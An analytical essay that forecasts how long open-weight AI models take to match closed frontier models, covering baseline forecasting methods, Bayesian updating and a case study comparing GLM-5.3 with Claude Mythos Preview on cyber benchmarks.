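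Policy could provide a cleaner test if it changed Chinese companies' access to either chips or model outputs, but not both. McGuire argues that fully restricting China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools would produce a lead "measured in years, not months". If the lag grew after these restrictions, forecasters couldn't tell whether the loss of chips or of model outputs was responsible. Jessica Brandt, also of CFR, proposes sanctions on companies that distill American models without permission. Sanctions that stopped distillation without affecting the supply of chips would show how much of the followers' pace depends on distillation. The American export rules of January 2026 could test the effect of chips instead, by giving Chinese companies more of them.

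### Estimating when a capability will spread

Forecasters can use a steady lag over a short period without knowing which mechanism is at work. Under either mechanism, followers should reach today's frontier after about the same time as before, as long as inputs and access don't change much. That condition is reasonable to assume for several months, because developers are usually already working on their next models with chips they have.

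The relevant quantity is the wait between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that scores at least as high. This is usually longer than the follower's lag at release, because a new follower tends to overshoot the older model it is matching. Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores give these waits:

| Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Qwen3-235B | 220 days |
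| o3 (April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.6 | 256 days |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Kimi K2.6 | 195 days |

The waits range from six to nine and a half months, although the same open-weight models were only three to six months behind at release. If the wait for an open-weight model to match Claude Fable 5.2's general level is as long, the first one will appear between late May and late August 2027.

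Holding the score gap constant gives a very different date. If the gap stayed at 8 points and the frontier kept rising by 2.2 points a month, an open-weight model would reach 174 by the end of February. That forecast requires the followers to have doubled their speed when the leaders did. The forecast based on past lags requires only that they repeat the leaders' progress after the usual delay, as they did after reasoning models appeared.

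Four waits are too few to give a reliable range, and a match could come early. Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a month after Sonnet's release. The general index may also give the wrong date for a specific skill, so a defender should use waits for that skill where they exist.

The estimate is much less reliable for models that don't exist yet. To say when open-weight models will reach the 2028 frontier, a forecaster must predict the leaders' releases as well as the followers' delay. By then, the supply of chips and access to leading models may have changed.

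## Forecasting how long the gap will take to change

Forecasters can score the prediction that an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2 by late August 2027 because it specifies a closed model, an index and a date, unlike a prediction that "the gap will close soon".

### Fixing the question

A forecasting question has to specify how the gap will be measured, because estimates for the same model can differ. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, while yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. A forecast that the next leading open-weight model would be "less than five months behind" would have been right on the cyber and Intelligence Index estimates but wrong on CAISI's overall estimate.

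Estimates from a single institute may measure different things. Epoch AI lists lags of three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, about seven in September and six to seven in October. The last two are for furniture assembly and cybersecurity alone, so the four figures don't show that the overall gap doubled in a year. The lag also depends on which models are compared with the frontier. Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year, a much longer lag than that of the best open-weight models.

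A usable question about the middle of 2027 might read: "On 30 June 2027, how many days will have passed since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index?" This names the two groups, the index and its version, and uses the strict count. Because it measures the lag on a single day, the answer will include the time since the open-weight model's release. A careful forecaster would also set a deadline for scores, such as 31 July, because new models are often scored weeks after release, and would say how to resolve the question if Artificial Analysis retires the index.

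A prediction's headline can also differ from the calculation behind it. Dborin's headline gave 3 December 2026 as the release date of a frontier open-source model, whereas the fitted line showed the lag reaching zero that day. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, 175 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count. A generous judge could call Ergo a frontier model and score the headline as nearly perfect, but a 175-day lag is far from the line's forecast of zero.

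Asking whether the lag has *changed* also requires a minimum size of change. The four overall leaders in Raschka's series have an average lag at release of 90 days and a scatter of about 30. If a forecaster compares them with the next four leaders, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

30 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 21 days

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 2.8 standard errors, or 60 days. The five ECI leaders from May 2025 to April 2026 came out 82 days apart on average, so four more would take until late September 2027. A question about the reading on 30 June can resolve on time, but one about a lasting two-month change probably needs to stay open until the autumn.

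### Baselines

A forecast is only useful if it beats a simple rule. The no-change forecast and the average of past lags are two such rules, and both ignore any trend. A third rule, the damped trend, follows the recent trend but lets it fade. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed it in 1985, after noticing that straight trend lines tend to overshoot when forecasters extend them far ahead. With x₁ to xₙ as the past lags at release and h as the number of months ahead, the forecasts are

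no change: xₙ

average: (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

damped trend: level + (δ + δ² + … + δʰ) × slope

The level is the current lag, usually smoothed a little, and the slope is its recent change per month. The damping factor δ lies between 0 and 1. The forecast is a straight line at the current slope if δ is 1, and the no-change forecast if δ is 0. With δ at 0.8, the lag changes by 80% of the slope in the first month, 64% in the second and 51% in the third, and the total change never exceeds four times the original slope.

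The next table applies these rules to Raschka's four overall leaders. The lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 100 days after K3's, so the latest slope is −9.4 days a month.

| Rule | Forecast lag at release, 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| No change | 64 days |
| Average of the four | 90 days |
| Straight line through the last two | −10 days (open-weight models ahead) |
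| The same slope, damped with δ = 0.8 | 33 days |
| Slope through all four, damped with δ = 0.8 | 62 days |

The straight-line forecast is that open-weight models will take the lead in late May 2027. That date depends entirely on two releases, between which the lag fell by 31 days. With a scatter of 30 days in each lag, the difference between two lags has a standard error of 42 days, which is larger than the fall. Over all four releases, the lag fell by less than a day a month, so the forecast in the last row is very close to the no-change forecast.

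Forecasting competitions give a good reason to distrust straight-line forecasts. In the 2018 M4 competition, run by the statistician Spyros Makridakis, the organizers hid the most recent part of 100,000 real series, mostly from business and economics, and compared how well different methods predicted it. A standard method that extends the latest trend in a straight line had an average error of 13.8%, compared with 13.6% for a no-change forecast adjusted for seasons and 12.7% for the damped trend.

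On average, extrapolating a trend was slightly less accurate than ignoring it, and damping the trend was more accurate than either. Damping reduced the straight line's error by only about 8%, and AI lags may behave differently from sales figures. But even the yearly series in M4 had at least 13 observations from which to estimate a slope. Raschka's list has four, so its slope should be damped more than the slopes in M4 were.

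The average lag seems the best starting point for a mid-2027 forecast, because the lags have swung above and below it. A forecaster using the no-change rule would start 26 days lower, which is less than the scatter of a single release.

### How long a steady stretch lasts

All of these rules can fail badly if the lag shifts to a new level, as it did in 2024. One way to estimate the chance of another shift is to count the past ones. If there were k shifts in T months, the hazard rate is λ = k/T per month, and the chance of at least one shift in the next t months is

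P(shift) = 1 − exp(−λ × t)

The general lag has changed sharply twice since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It collapsed in the middle of 2024, then grew again after the first reasoning models came out that September. Two shifts in 45 months give a rate of 0.044 a month, so the chance of another in the seven months to the end of June 2027 is 27%.

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% interval for the underlying rate puts the chance of a shift by then between 4% and 67%. The count is also debatable. Someone who regards 2024 as a single disturbance, in which the lag dipped and recovered, would count one shift and estimate a 14% chance. In cyber, AISI's measurements contain one possible shift in about 18 months, which would imply a 32% chance.

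The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that needs no past shifts at all, only the age of the present stretch. Suppose somebody observes a stretch at a random moment of its life. The fraction that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so there is an even chance that it lies between one quarter and three quarters. If three quarters have passed, the remaining time is a third of the age. If only one quarter has passed, it is three times the age. In general, for a stretch that is already a months old,

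P(lasts at least t more months) = a / (a + t)

Epoch AI's steady stretch was five months old at the end of May 2026, so under the rule it had an even chance of ending 1.7 to 15 months later, between mid-July 2026 and late August 2027. The 95% range is four days to more than 16 years.

Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. Under the rule, it had a 50% chance of standing for between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

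The rule works only if the moment of observation is random, and for the AI lag it isn't. Epoch AI's window began on 1 January only because the year did, so the window's five-month length doesn't measure the age of the stretch. An analyst could get almost any answer by choosing when the stretch started. If it started in September 2024, it was 27 months old by December 2026, and the even-chance range becomes 9 to 81 months. The chance of its ending by the middle of 2027 falls from 58% for a five-month-old stretch to 21%.

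The physicist Carlton Caves objected that the rule also ignores whatever else people know. He offered to bet Gott that a group of elderly dogs would not live to twice their current age. The rule gives every dog an even chance of doing so, whether it is one year old or fourteen, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would take Caves's side of the bet on the fourteen-year-old. People also know a lot about AI lags, including the dates of export rules and how often Chinese developers release models.

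Gott's rule is still a reasonable prior for a forecaster who knows nothing else. It gives the same answer as a constant hazard rate when the forecaster has seen only the start of the stretch and considers every order of magnitude for the rate equally likely. A forecaster who can count two past shifts has more evidence. For the general lag, if the stretch starts in September 2024, the two methods happen to give similar chances of a shift by the middle of 2027, 27% and 21%, so one in four is a fair estimate.

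### A forecast for 30 June 2027

The reading on 30 June will be the leading open-weight model's lag at release plus the number of days since its release. Past leaders on Raschka's list suggest a lag at release of 90 days. If a new leader arrives every 82 days, the time since release averages 41 days on a random day. The central forecast is therefore 131 days, compared with 93 days on 3 December 2026.

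The range has to cover several kinds of error:

- The lag at release has a typical forecast error of 33 days. With only four past lags to estimate it from, the 80% range for that part alone is 35 to 145 days.
- The leader's age could be anything from 0 to 82 days if releases are regular.
- There is a one-in-four chance that the lag shifts to a new level. Nobody knows which, so this calculation treats every reading from 0 to 14 months as equally likely after a shift, which is the range seen since 2023.

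Combining them gives a median of four and a half months and an 80% range from two to nine months. The lag has about a 25% chance of exceeding six months and about a 5% chance of being under one month.

The lag would reach the upper end of the range if the next open-weight leader were late, even with no change in the underlying race. If no open-weight model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro by 30 June, the lag will be 302 days, or almost ten months.

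On the ECI, the same method gives a central forecast of 6.7 months instead of 4.3. The five leading releases there had an average lag of 163 days, to which the method adds 41 days of age. The choice of index therefore changes the forecast by more than two months, which is more than an ordinary new release should change it.

### How far one release should move the forecast

Suppose a new open-weight leader arrives at the end of February 2027. The forecaster has to decide whether its lag is ordinary scatter around 90 days or a sign that the level has shifted. By then the chance of a shift since December, at the rate above, is about 12%. Bayes' rule updates it:

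new odds of a shift = old odds × (chance of this lag after a shift / chance of this lag without one)

A lag of 240 days, for example, is about 13 times as likely after a shift as without one, so the chance of a shift rises from 12% to 65%. If p is the updated chance, the forecast for the next leader's lag is

forecast = (1 − p) × new average + p × new lag

| Lag of the new leader | Average of all five | Chance of a shift | Forecast for the next leader | Change from 90 days |
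|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 78 days | 12% | 72 days | −18 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 3% | 90 days | 0 |
| 150 days | 102 days | 12% | 108 days | +18 |
| 200 days | 112 days | 39% | 147 days | +57 |
| 240 days | 120 days | 65% | 198 days | +108 |

A surprise of 60 days in either direction should move the forecast by less than a third of that, while someone using the no-change forecast would move it by the full 60 days. This applies to most releases that make headlines. A lag of 30 days would be the shortest on Raschka's list, and people would probably say that open-weight models had caught up, but the forecast for the next leader should fall by only 18 days.

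Scatter of the usual size almost never produces a surprise of 150 days, so after one the forecaster should mostly give up the old average. The exact figures depend on treating every lag after a shift as equally likely, but under any reasonable assumption the forecast would change a little after a small surprise and a lot after an extreme one.

The release date also affects the 30 June reading. A model released on 28 February that still leads on 30 June will be 122 days old, so even if its lag at release was 90 days, the reading would be 212. As the deadline gets closer, the timing of the next release matters more than the models' capabilities. If the leader is 82 days old on 29 June, a successor released that day with the same lag at release would lower the reading by 82 days, but delaying it to 1 July would leave the reading unchanged. Asking for the average reading over April, May and June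 would make the result depend much less on this timing.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, inferred from a lag of 8 to 12 months that open models of the same class as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were 4 to 8 months away. That would put their arrival between October 2026 and February 2027.

The two ranges don't quite match if the count starts from the public announcement. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement to 7 April, and 8 to 12 months after that is December 2026 to April 2027. The ranges match if the count starts around February, before the public knew about the model. A forecast should therefore include the start date of its lag, because a two-month difference is half the width of Mollick's range.

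By the standard of building exploits, the most likely match came before the start of Mollick's range. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview's announcement, and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights followed about 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Mythos Preview's announcement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged the two models similarly strong at building exploits.

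A count of successful exploits supports them. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to figures reported alongside Interconnects' commentary on the model. If both had 410 attempts, their success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. That 1.5-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test doesn't show that either model is better.

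Other measures put GLM-5.3 further ahead or further behind. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it was more than 20 points below Mythos 5. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, but still behind the leaders. On Epoch's cyber index, where Barry found the lag of six to seven months, GLM-5.3 was also 5 points below Mythos Preview in October.

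Mollick can also fairly be read as writing about general capability, because he referred to a class of models and Mythos Preview was not only a hacking tool. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, belongs to the same class. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level on the Progress Index on 4 November.

| What counts as a match | First open-weight model | When | Mollick's range |
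|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known vulnerabilities as well as Mythos 5 (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | Too late |
| Building exploits about as well as Mythos Preview (Anthropic's judgement) | GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | Too late |
| General level of Claude Fable 5 (Progress Index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Correct |
| Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's cyber index | None by mid-October | Not yet known | Still open |

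The forecast was too slow on half of these readings, correct on one and undecided on the last. We can't tell from Mollick's wording alone which verdict is right. The exploit-building row matters most to someone defending a computer network, because an attacker doesn't need a model that equals Mythos Preview at everything. By that standard, a defender who trusted the forecast would have had at least a month less to prepare than expected.

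Real attacks would be a poor test of a match. Interconnects pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. But the lack of attributed attacks depends on attackers and defenders as much as on the model. A test on real software is better evidence of capability. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

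A shorter lag would have given a better forecast for exploit-building. In July, AISI published a range of four to seven months. Counted from Mythos Preview's announcement, that gives a match between 7 August and 7 November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out near the start of that period. AISI had warned against using its range to predict when followers would match a jump this large, so some of the success was probably luck.

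There was also a good argument for a much longer wait. Epoch AI found in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on an early version of its cyber index. If followers simply track the trend from a distance, the wait for a match is

wait = usual lag + lead over the trend

With a usual lag of six to seven months, this gives 13 to 14 months, or May to June 2027. But GLM-5.3 came within 5 points of Mythos Preview in less than five months. At the index's usual pace of about 1.17 points a month, followers would cover the remaining 5 points in a little over four months, by early January 2027. That is within Mollick's range and well before the date from the trend. Mythos Preview may have looked so far ahead because progress in cyber was speeding up. If so, the old trend line was the wrong baseline for both leaders and followers.
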